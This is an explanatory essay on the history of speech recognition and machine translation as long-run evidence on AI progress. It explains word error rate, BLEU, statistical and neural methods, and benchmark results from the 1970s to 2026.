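# Speech recognition and machine translation as long-run evidence on AI progress

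## How are speech recognition and machine translation scored?

Automatic speech recognition is the task of turning recorded speech into written words, and machine translation is the task of turning text in one language into text with the same meaning in another. Both are about as old as the computer. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested translating by computer, and by 1952 engineers at Bell Labs had built a machine that recognised spoken digits. For much of the time since, researchers in both fields have run competing systems on the same recordings or documents and published the scores.

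People who forecast AI progress consult these scores because few other language tasks have a public record nearly as long. Most benchmarks (shared tests with a common score) saturate, meaning that every good system scores near the top and the test no longer separates them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that this happens too quickly for benchmarks to capture long-run trends. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models, but the series starts only in 2012. The record for speech goes back much further. ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, started paying rival groups to build speech systems in 1971. According to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), ARPA's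 programmes came to hold a "bakeoff" about once a year, where laboratories could see whose ideas had cut errors and borrow them. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations from the early 1990s, was still used as a test thirty years later.

In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Hannun (2021) reviewed speech recognition in the 2010s and tried to predict the 2020s. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) used the history of machine translation as guidance on large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and its successors). One lesson they drew was that progress is not continuous. Checking a lesson like that requires some care about what the scores measure and what went into the systems being scored.

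### Word error rate

Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate, or WER. A person first writes out what the speakers said, and this correct transcript serves as the reference. A scoring program then lines up the system's output with the reference and finds the smallest number of one-word changes that separates the two. A change can be a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a word the system left out) or an insertion (a word nobody said). With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

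WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower word error rate is better. Suppose a speaker says "the train to Boston leaves at nine" and the system writes "train to Austin leaves at about nine". The system has dropped "the", replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and added "about". That makes three errors for seven spoken words, or 43%. The two sentences have to be aligned before errors are counted, because comparing them position by position would give six errors.

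WER can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words, while N counts only the words in the reference. If the speaker says "recognise speech" and the system writes "wreck a nice beach", it makes two substitutions and two insertions against a two-word reference, for a WER of 200%. Whole test sets rarely score that badly, but single sentences come close. Jurafsky and Martin work through a telephone utterance with a 13-word reference, six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, which gives a WER of 76.9%.

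The standard tool for counting errors is sclite, a free program from the US standards institute NIST. Before running a scorer, researchers usually tidy both texts by fixed rules, so that differences such as "I'm" versus "I am", or a missing "um", don't count as errors. Every remaining word has equal weight, so getting "Tuesday" wrong counts as much as getting "of" wrong. This is one of several weaknesses that complicate comparisons between decades.

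### BLEU

Counting edits against one correct answer doesn't work well for translation, because most sentences have many acceptable translations. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) calls the choice among them "largely a matter of taste". The field settled on a score called BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It measures how many short word sequences the system's output shares with a human reference translation.

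An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the n-gram precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (Each n-gram in the reference can count only as often as it occurs there, so a system gains nothing by writing "the the the".) BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

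BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. When the output is shorter, BP = exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing very little, since precision is calculated only from the words in the output.

In an example from lecture slides by Waszczuk (2018), the reference is "Israeli officials are responsible for airport security", and the system writes "airport security Israeli officials are responsible".

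| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 words | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 words | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The product of the precisions is 0.133, and its fourth root is 0.604. The output has six words and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 7/6), or 0.846. Multiplying 0.604 by 0.846 gives about 0.51, or a BLEU score of about 51 on a 100-point scale.

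A second output in the same slides, "Israeli officials responsibility of airport safety", shares three single words and one pair with the reference but no run of three. That puts a zero in the product, which makes the whole score zero. Researchers therefore add up the n-gram counts over an entire test set, usually hundreds or thousands of sentences, before they calculate the precisions. BLEU is useful mainly for ranking systems on the same test set, and a score of 51 doesn't mean that 51% of the words or sentences are right. Even for ranking, BLEU has known faults.

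### The formula that both fields shared

For decades, speech recognition and machine translation shared a mathematical basis as well as the practice of regular scoring. Statistical speech recognition and early statistical translation started from the same idea in probability theory.

In both cases the system receives some input (a recording, or a French sentence) and has to choose an English sentence W. The sensible choice is the W that is most probable given the input. Bayes' theorem rewrites that probability:

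P(W | input) = P(input | W) × P(W) / P(input)

The input is the same whichever W the system considers, so the denominator can't affect the choice. What remains is to find the W that maximises

P(input | W) × P(W)

Frederick Jelinek, who directed IBM's speech recognition group in the 1970s, states the speech problem in exactly this form, with acoustic data as the input. For translation, Brown and colleagues proposed treating a French sentence as if its author had first had an English sentence in mind, which then came out in French. Translating into English then means recovering that English sentence. In a 1993 sequel, *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues named the result the "Fundamental Equation of Machine Translation", but admitted that it was "fanciful at best" as a picture of how people translate.

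The 1993 paper gives a good reason for modeling the probability of the French given the English, when the goal is the probability of the English given the French. The first factor, P(input | W), is large for any string of English words that accounts for the French, whether or not the string is grammatical. The second, P(W), is large for any well-formed English sentence, whatever the French was about. The product of the two is large only for a sentence that is both faithful and well-formed. The translation models of the time gave most of their probability to ill-formed strings of words. That was harmless when the strings were French, because the French sentence was given and already well-formed, but it would have ruined the English output.

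Saphra and colleagues also point to a practical advantage of the split. Estimating P(input | W) requires scarce matched examples (recordings with transcripts or sentences with translations), while P(W) can be estimated from text in the output language alone.

P(W) is a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It usually calculates the probability of a sequence by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. Almost every long history of words is unique, so early models used only the last few words. A trigram model uses only the previous two, and estimates the probabilities by counting how often each word follows each pair in a large body of text.

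So both kinds of system contained ancestors of today's language models, and sometimes they used the same model. For their 1990 translation paper, Brown and colleagues tested a trigram model that IBM had built for speech recognition. They shuffled the words of 38 short English sentences and looked for the order to which the model gave the highest probability. It was the original order for 24 sentences, and for another eight the new order kept the meaning. Some of the same people also worked on both problems. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls a young physicist, Robert Mercer, joining the speech group, and both of them later co-authored the translation paper.

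*High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces figures from an experiment by Lee and Chen, who changed the language model, P(W), in a speech recogniser and kept everything else fixed. The WER was 7.4% with a model that used only the previous word and 5.1% with one that used the previous two, so nearly a third of the errors went away without any improvement in how the system handled sound.

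Saphra and colleagues note that those early language models were rarely products in their own right. Many modern systems no longer separate the two factors. In Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, a single neural network takes in the audio and outputs the text. Jurafsky and Martin describe the part that outputs the text as essentially a language model with the audio as additional context.

### Data, compute and method

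A model gets these probabilities from training, which sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters, using examples, called training data. In a small-scale translation experiment in 1990, Brown and colleagues had about 81 million parameters to set and 40,000 pairs of sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both French and English. They began by assuming that each of 9,000 French words was an equally likely translation of each of 9,000 English words. Then they repeatedly adjusted the parameters to make the observed sentence pairs more probable. By the end, the model gave "le" as the most likely translation of "the", and "bravo" as the most likely translation of "hear". English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!", and the model could not learn that this is peculiar to parliaments because all its training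 data came from one.

A neural network is a different kind of model that also has to be trained. Instead of tables of counted or estimated probabilities, it has layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit combines the outputs of the previous layer using adjustable weights. These weights are the network's parameters, and a large network can have many billions of them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the language models in their study, Ho and colleagues use the approximation

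training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × amount of training data

with the data measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A network with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

People usually credit progress to data, compute and method. Method is a fairly broad category. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" to cover the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and even how a fixed amount of compute is divided between a bigger model and more data. Hannun credits the progress in speech recognition during the 2010s to the same three inputs: large transcribed data sets, faster graphics processors, and better learning algorithms and model designs.

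Saying that all three helped is easy. Saying how much each one helped requires a common unit, and the most widely used is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which an older method's training compute must grow to match a newer method's result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps. Measure the score of the old method at some amount of compute C. Measure the score of the new method at the same C. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to reach the new score. Then divide C′ by C. With invented numbers:

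- Older method: 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP gives a WER of 12%, and 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP gives 10%.
- Newer method: 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP gives a WER of 10%, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, instead interprets the same quantity as a reduction in compute, so a gain of 2 means reaching the same result with half the compute.

The unit is easy to misinterpret. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a method equivalent to five times the compute in general. Better data can also be mistaken for a better method. If someone cleans up the training text and the model then needs less compute to reach the same score, the calculation shows a gain. Epoch AI's essay counts data quality and algorithms together for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, because a new method may help a little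 in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. When a gain is scale-dependent in this way, there is no single answer to how much the method contributed.

### Four periods

Both fields have gone through roughly the same sequence of methods, though not at the same time.

| Period | Speech recognition | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and stored patterns | 1950s to 1970s | 1950s to 1980s |
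| Statistical | First systems in the 1970s, dominant by the 1990s | Weaver's proposal in 1949, IBM's first system around 1990, dominant in the 2000s |
| Neural | From about 2012 | From about 2014 |
| Large language models | 2020s | 2020s |

In the first period, machine translation relied on rules that people wrote by hand. IBM's researchers described earlier approaches this way in their patent *Method and system for natural language translation*, and named statistical speech recognition as the source of the alternative. Early speech recognisers mostly compared incoming sound with stored patterns, and in the 1970s some groups tried to add expert knowledge. According to Huang, Baker and Reddy's *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, the Hearsay system at Carnegie Mellon University had a separate module for each kind of expertise, and the modules exchanged information as they worked.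 Its rivals Dragon and Harpy represented every level of knowledge in the same way, as a hidden Markov model, and their approach won. In this statistical model, the observed sounds come from a chain of unobserved states, each of which depends only on the state before it.

The boundaries in the table are less sharp than they look, which matters when measuring what happened at them. The first neural speech recognisers to overtake the older systems, around 2012, kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the part that matched sounds to states. By Jurafsky and Martin's account, researchers had already built such hybrids by about 1990, with results close to those of the standard systems, but computers were then too slow to train large ones. One group had to design its own circuit boards to train a network with a single hidden layer of 4,000 units.

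## How did speech recognition errors fall from the 1970s to 2026?

The long record of speech recognition scores starts with ARPA's programme of 1971 to 1976, which had an unusually specific target. The scientists who proposed it wanted a system that could take in connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. They allowed five years to build it and about 300 million computer instructions to process each second of speech. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes how a group at Carnegie Mellon University met the target by building a series of systems it planned to discard and learning from each one.

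### Hearsay, Dragon and Harpy

The group demonstrated Hearsay-I in June 1972. Its modules for sounds, grammar and meaning wrote guesses about parts of the sentence into a shared store called the blackboard, where other modules could confirm, extend or reject them. In one test task, recognising spoken chess moves, the meaning module used the chess position to rule out interpretations early. Hearsay-I had a word error rate of 7% on chess, for which its builders had trained it carefully, and an average of 45% over a wide range of tasks.

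James Baker's Dragon followed in April 1974. It combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the sounds in one network of states. Each path through the network was an allowed way of pronouncing an allowed sentence, and Dragon recognised a sentence by finding the path that best matched the recording. It searched all the paths in parallel, so an unclear first word couldn't make it discard the right answer early. It got 51% of sentences wrong on average, against 69% for Hearsay-I, but took 5 to 10 times as long. The tasks were still small. One test of a simplified Dragon used vocabularies of 24 to 194 words.

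Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes an attempt to find out which design choices in those two systems mattered. In Harpy, Lowerre kept Dragon's single network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Harpy therefore wasn't strictly a hidden Markov model, although *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* groups it with Dragon. Most of the time saved came from a method called beam search, which dropped every path that scored much worse than the best one so far as the program worked through the recording. It kept more paths when their scores were close. Harpy typically had to compare only about 3% of the network with the sound.

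On the programme's document retrieval task, with 1,011 words, Harpy had a WER of 3% and misunderstood 5% of sentences. It also used about a tenth of the computing budget. Three other systems reached the end of the programme in 1976 with comparable tests:

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Words the grammar allowed next, on average | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
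| Harpy | 5% | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 33 or 46 | 85 |
| HWIM | 56% | 196 | 500 |
| SDC | 76% | 105 | 92 |

Harpy's lead is weaker evidence for the single network than it looks. The grammars of HWIM and SDC allowed three to six times as many words at each point as Harpy's, which makes recognition much harder. Harpy and Hearsay-II did share a task, but the Hearsay-II results come from only 22 sentences, and its developers had reorganised its modules a few weeks before the deadline. Hearsay-II's developers attributed Harpy's advantage partly to its wider search and partly to its better rules for how sounds change where two words meet, which Hearsay-II could have used too. Harpy's developers had also debugged and tuned their system far more, which was easier because each test run took so little computing.

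Harpy's 3% error rate also depended on tuning the system to each speaker with about 20 training sentences. On strings of spoken digits, its WER was 2% with sound templates tuned to each speaker, but rose to 7% when one set of templates was used for 20 speakers, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

Later recognisers combined Dragon's probabilities with Harpy's beam search. This was controversial at first because linguists knew that no natural language is a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* answers that the designer chooses what goes into a state. If the previous word matters, for example, the designer can give each possible previous word its own state. The resulting model approximates speech, and how well it does so has to be tested.

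### How a hidden Markov model recogniser works

By the 2000s nearly every large recogniser had the same basic design, which *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) describes in detail. The hidden Markov model supplies the P(input | W) term in the Bayes formula, which is the probability of the sound given the words.

The recogniser first turns the recording into numbers. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a window of about 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. It measures the energy in about 20 frequency bands, which are narrower at low pitches because human hearing separates those pitches more finely. It then compresses these measurements and adds figures for how fast they are changing. Each window becomes a list of about 40 numbers, called a frame, so one second of speech becomes 100 frames.

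English has about 40 basic sounds, called phones. The word "bat" has three. Each phone has a small model, usually with three states that correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. At every 10-millisecond step, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with a fixed probability for each. Because it can stay in a state, the same model fits both long and short versions of a vowel. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones in each word, and the recogniser chains the phone models into words and the words into sentences. The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which state produced each frame.

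The model also needs the probability that a given state would produce a given frame. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each of the 40 numbers. But a bell curve has a single peak, while men and women, or speakers with different accents, produce the same phone in several distinct clusters. Engineers therefore added several bell curves together. For state j and frame y, this Gaussian mixture is

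b_j(y) = c_j1 × N_j1(y) + c_j2 × N_j2(y) + … + c_jM × N_jM(y)

where each N is a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and the weights c add up to 1.

Another difficulty is that a phone sounds different depending on its neighbours. "Mood" and "cool" have the same vowel in the dictionary, but the surrounding consonants make it sound quite different in each. So engineers gave each phone a separate model for every combination of left and right neighbour. With 40 phones that makes 40³, or 64,000, possible models, and most of the combinations are rare or missing in any training set. They therefore grouped similar states and let each group share one mixture. A decision tree sorted the states into groups, using questions such as whether the next sound is a nasal like "n" or "m". A large system had 1,000 to 10,000 distinct states after grouping.

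Training has a circular problem. The transcripts give the words, but nobody has marked which of the 100 frames in each second belongs to which state. Anyone who knew the states could calculate their means, and anyone who knew the means could work out the states. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, breaks the circle by alternating between the two:

1. Start with every state the same, using the mean and spread of all the training data.
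2. With the current model, calculate for every frame the probability that it came from each state.
3. Recalculate each state's mean and spread, weighting each frame by that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model stops improving.

Suppose each frame were a single number, three frames had the values 2, 4 and 10, and the current model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a certain state produced them. The state's new mean would be (0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 3.2. Each round raises the probability of the training recordings under the model, or leaves it unchanged, until that probability reaches a peak, which may not be the highest one. Hinton, Deng and colleagues call the arrival of EM in the 1970s the biggest single advance in the field's history in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012).

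What remains is the search for the best sentence. The number of possible paths through the states is astronomical, but the recogniser doesn't have to score them one at a time. The best path that reaches state j at time t must extend the best path to some state at time t − 1. So it is enough to keep one score φ for each state at each step:

φ_j(t) = [the largest value of φ_i(t − 1) × a_ij over all states i] × b_j(y_t)

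Here a_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j. At the end of the recording, the program takes the state with the best score and traces its path back to read off the words. Beam search reduces the computation further by dropping low-scoring paths along the way.

Engineers also had to depart from the Bayes formula because the acoustic model treats each frame as independent of the others once the state is known, which can't be true of overlapping windows. They multiplied the logarithm of the language model's probability by a factor found by trial and error, typically between 8 and 20, and adjusted the score for each extra word. Although the statistical method was based on probability theory, a good deal of its accuracy came from adjustments like these.

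### Harder tests, from read sentences to telephone calls

For most of the 1980s, computers could handle either large vocabularies or unfamiliar speakers, but not both. Each large-vocabulary system worked for only one speaker, who had to pause between words. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, from 1987, was the first system to recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from people who weren't in its training recordings. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* attributes this mainly to training the hidden Markov models on more speech from many more people.

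By 1991, several systems got 96% of words right in continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, according to Juang and Rabiner, two engineers at Bell Labs. That is a WER of about 4%, slightly higher than the 3% Harpy had achieved on a vocabulary of the same size fifteen years earlier. But the newer systems worked for any speaker, without the training sentences that Harpy needed.

Over the next decade, DARPA and NIST again moved to harder kinds of speech whenever systems did well on the current one, and the best error rate rose each time. The tests of the late 1980s and early 1990s used people reading sentences aloud, with vocabularies that grew from 1,000 words to 5,000 and then 20,000. By 1996, the best systems for large-vocabulary dictation had WERs between 5% and 10%. The tests had already moved on to radio and television news, where speakers change and music may play in the background,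 and to telephone conversations, where people were speaking to each other rather than to a machine.

For broadcast news, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, give a best WER of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before. Those systems could use as much computing time as they liked. When NIST limited them to ten times the length of the recording, the best result in 1998 was 16.1%. So the limit cost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in a year. (Half of the 1998 test came from a newer period than the 1997 one, so the match is only rough.)

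Telephone conversations were much harder to transcribe. In April 1995, the best system on Switchboard had a WER of 43%, even after adapting to each speaker. In NIST's autumn 1997 evaluation, the best results were 35.1% on Switchboard-II, a follow-up collection, and 53.7% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. The best score across both was 44.9%. In NIST's March 2000 evaluation, which again mixed Switchboard and CallHome calls, the best single system, from Cambridge University, had a WER of 25.4% (NIST, 2000). Combining the outputs of several systems lowered this to 25.1%.

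Part of the fall from 44.9% to 25.4% in under three years probably came from an easier test. Dragon Systems, the software company Baker had co-founded, had an error rate of 48.9% in 1997. In 2000 it submitted results from its 1998 system, which had an error rate of 30.0%. Either Dragon had removed nearly two-fifths of its errors in a single year, or the calls in the 2000 test were easier to recognise. Dragon's 1998 system and the Cambridge system of 2000 were tested on the same recordings, so test difficulty doesn't explain why Cambridge's error rate was 4.6 points lower.

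| Date | Speech | Best WER |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,011-word retrieval task, tuned to the speaker | 3% |
| 1991 | 1,000-word continuous speech, any speaker | about 4% |
| April 1995 | Switchboard telephone calls | 43% |
| 1996 | Large-vocabulary dictation, any speaker | 5–10% |
| 1997 | Broadcast news | 16.2% |
| Autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II telephone calls | 35.1% |
| Autumn 1997 | CallHome telephone calls | 53.7% |
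| 1998 | Broadcast news | 13.5% |
| March 2000 | Switchboard and CallHome together | 25.4% (25.1% with systems combined) |
| Spring 2003 test, best statistical score listed in 2012 | Telephone calls from the Fisher collection | 18.6% |

The table's error rates show progress only within one kind of speech, and only if the recordings stay comparable. A single curve from 1976 to the present would therefore be meaningless.

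NIST kept raising the difficulty of its tests after 2000. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the 2002 round covered news, telephone calls and meetings in English, and also required systems to identify who was speaking when. The autumn 2004 round included Mandarin and Arabic. From 2005 to 2009, the series concentrated on meetings, where microphones may be far away and people talk at once.

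Researchers used the Fisher calls in the spring 2003 test as a standard benchmark for years. Hinton and colleagues list an error rate of 18.6% on these calls for a strong statistical system that was trained on 2,000 hours of speech and adapted to each speaker. The system processed the recordings several times before the results were combined.

That description is typical of the 2000s. Laboratories kept the hidden Markov model and improved the techniques around it. One improvement was discriminative training, which adjusts the model so that the correct transcript scores higher than the wrong transcripts that compete with it. EM makes the correct transcript more probable without taking those competitors into account. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes new forms of discriminative training, along with models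 of each sound that depend on a stretch of seven phones. Gales and Young call the combined result "steady and significant progress", but the systems became very complicated to build.

### Deep networks replace the Gaussian mixtures

Between about 2009 and 2012, researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures in these systems with a deep neural network (a network with several hidden layers). They kept the states, the dictionary, the language model and the search.

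A mixture gives the probability of a frame given a state. A network gives the reverse, the probability of each state given the sound. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

P(frame | state) ∝ P(state | frame) / P(state)

P(state) is how often the state occurs in the training data. The rest of the recognizer could then use the network's output as if it had come from a Gaussian mixture. Training the network still required a Gaussian system to first label each frame of the recordings with a state, and the better that system was, the better the network turned out.

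Hinton and colleagues give two main reasons why replacing Gaussian mixtures with neural networks helped. The usual mixtures work well only if the numbers in a frame are nearly independent of each other, so they gain little from using several neighbouring frames together. A network has no such restriction, and researchers typically gave it 11 frames at once. Mixtures also use their parameters inefficiently. A person speaks by moving a few parts of the mouth and throat, so the sounds people can make occupy a thin, curved region among all the possible combinations of numbers, and a mixture needs a great many bell curves to cover that region.

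The early evidence came from TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences used to test new ideas. The best plain network got 20.7% of phones wrong, only slightly better than the best Gaussian system's 21.7%. The result that convinced many people came from telephone calls. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained both kinds of system at Microsoft on the same roughly 300 hours of Switchboard recordings, with over 9,000 states. They used no speaker adaptation and let each system process the test recordings only once. On the Fisher calls from 2003, the word error rate fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with the deep network, a reduction of about a third. On four other tasks less like the training data, the networks removed 22% to 28% of errors.

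Because the team changed one thing at a time, their results also show where the gain came from. Hinton and colleagues reproduce the steps:

| System | WER on the 2003 Fisher calls |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 29.4% |
| The same, plus five frames on either side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, about the same number of parameters | 19.6% |
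| Frames relabelled with the improved model | 18.6% |
| Smallest weights removed | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted, several passes | 18.6% |

A plain neural network did worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Including neighbouring frames improved it, and adding more layers helped most, by about six points. Pretraining the layers one by one on unlabelled sound, a technique that had attracted much of the attention, helped by less than one point here.

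The 27.4% system was a fair control for the experiment, but it was far from the best that the older method could do. Gaussian mixtures had already reached 18.6% with more than six times the data and a much more elaborate procedure, as the table's last row shows. The deep network matched that with 309 hours of data and one pass, which was a large gain in efficiency but barely lowered the record error rate on that test.

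Results on other test sets, from Microsoft, Google and IBM, point the same way.

| Task | Training data | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls in the 2000 test | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours (far more for the mixtures) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
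| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

Deep networks gained least on YouTube and broadcast news, the two tasks where the Gaussian system already adapted its input to each speaker. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this isn't proof, but it fits with what Microsoft's researchers found on Switchboard. Hand-designed corrections for differences between speakers helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because deep networks learn such corrections in their lower layers. If so, deep networks replaced part of the engineering of the 2000s, and their gains looked largest where a laboratory had left that engineering out.

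### Switchboard from 2011 to 2021

The takeover mattered most for what came after it. Researchers kept scoring new systems on the Switchboard calls from NIST's 2000 test, so for this period there is a series on fixed recordings:

| Year | Laboratory | WER on the Switchboard calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours | 17.1% |
| 2011 | Microsoft | 16.1% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
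| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

Errors halved in the four years after the deep network was introduced, and several ideas contributed. IBM's 2015 system, which made 23% fewer errors than the company's previous best, combined two types of network in one model and was trained on 2,000 hours of speech. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the sound, so it can detect a pattern even when a speaker's voice shifts it up or down in pitch. A recurrent network passes information from one frame to the next, so earlier frames can affect how it processes the current one. IBM also used neural language models to rescore the most promising transcripts.

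*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) describes a Microsoft system that combined the outputs of several networks of both types. Its error rates were 5.8% on the Switchboard calls and 11.0% on the CallHome calls, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers, though a claim of human parity depends heavily on how one tests the humans. The basic network designs were decades old, and the progress came from careful engineering and computers that could finally train them at this size.

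In March 2000, the best single system had a word error rate of 25.4% on Switchboard and CallHome combined. By 2016, the error rates were 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome.

The error rate fell more slowly after that. Microsoft reached 5.1% in 2017 by adding another type of network to the combination and improving its language models, and IBM didn't reach 4.3% until 2021. With so few errors left, mistakes in the reference transcripts start to matter, so the slowdown may be due as much to the test as to the systems.

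### End-to-end systems and large language models

The hybrid systems still needed hand-made parts: a pronunciation dictionary, a set of states, and an older recogniser to label the frames. An end-to-end system replaces these with one neural network that takes in sound and outputs text. Developers train the whole network together on recordings and their transcripts.

The old problem of matching frames to text remains, because a recording has many more frames than its transcript has letters. In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues introduced one solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a blank symbol. CTC turns a sequence of these symbols into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. With "–" as the blank, both "cc–aa–t" and "c–a–ttt" become "cat". Training raises the total probability of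 all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to specify which frame goes with which letter. The calculation is closely related to the one that EM uses for hidden Markov models.

CTC predicts the symbol for each frame independently of its other predictions, given the audio, so it captures little about spelling or grammar. An encoder-decoder network avoids this problem. Its encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder then produces the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on those vectors and on all the pieces before it. IBM's 4.3% error rate on Switchboard came from systems of this kind, and Whisper has the same basic structure.

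By merging all their components into one model, end-to-end systems lost the practical advantage of the older design, whose separate language model could learn from text alone. Recognisers built on large language models regain it. Developers take a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and attach an audio encoder to it. A small network called an adapter converts the encoder's vectors into the form in which the language model normally receives words. The language model then produces the transcript as it would continue any other text. This approach helps with rare names, technical terms and words that sound alike. However, when the sound is unclear or the speaker is silent, the system may output a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, a risk that was much smaller with older recognisers.

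By mid-2025 a system of this type, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, had topped the Open ASR Leaderboard with an average WER of 5.63%. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, runs the leaderboard on several English test sets, including audiobooks, business meetings and earnings calls. In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a WER of 1.7% for StepAudio 3 ASR, a recogniser from the Chinese company StepFun. The firm uses its own selection of recordings, so the drop from 5.63% to 1.7% doesn't measure a year's progress, just as the rise from Harpy's 3% to Switchboard's 43% doesn't mean speech recognition got worse.

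## How did machine translation improve from the 1950s to 2026?

Machine translation has no early score comparable to Harpy's 3%. For most of the twentieth century, developers demonstrated and sold systems, but nobody ran the same kind of test every year. Lasting annual scoring began only in 2001, so the evidence for the first half of this history comes from demonstrations, a committee report and buyers' decisions.

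### Hand-written rules

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed journalists in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Some rules swapped the order of two words, and others chose between two translations of a word by checking its neighbours. One translation was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told the press that machine translation might be achieved in important fields within three to five years.

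The organisers of the 1954 demonstration had picked sentences to suit the program. Ten years later, the US agencies funding machine translation research asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) whether it was worth the money. In its 1966 report, ALPAC found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It invited readers to compare recent output with the sentences from 1954, which were easier to read. The programs hadn't necessarily got worse, since the newer ones had to translate text that nobody had selected for them. Most US funding nevertheless ended.

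Commercial work continued. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, founded Systran in 1968. The US Air Force used its system from 1970 to read Russian scientific documents, and the European Commission bought a version in 1976. Such a system analyses the grammar of the source sentence, looks up the words in a bilingual dictionary, and applies rules to arrange the translated words in the target language. Engineers improve it by adding dictionary entries and rules one at a time.

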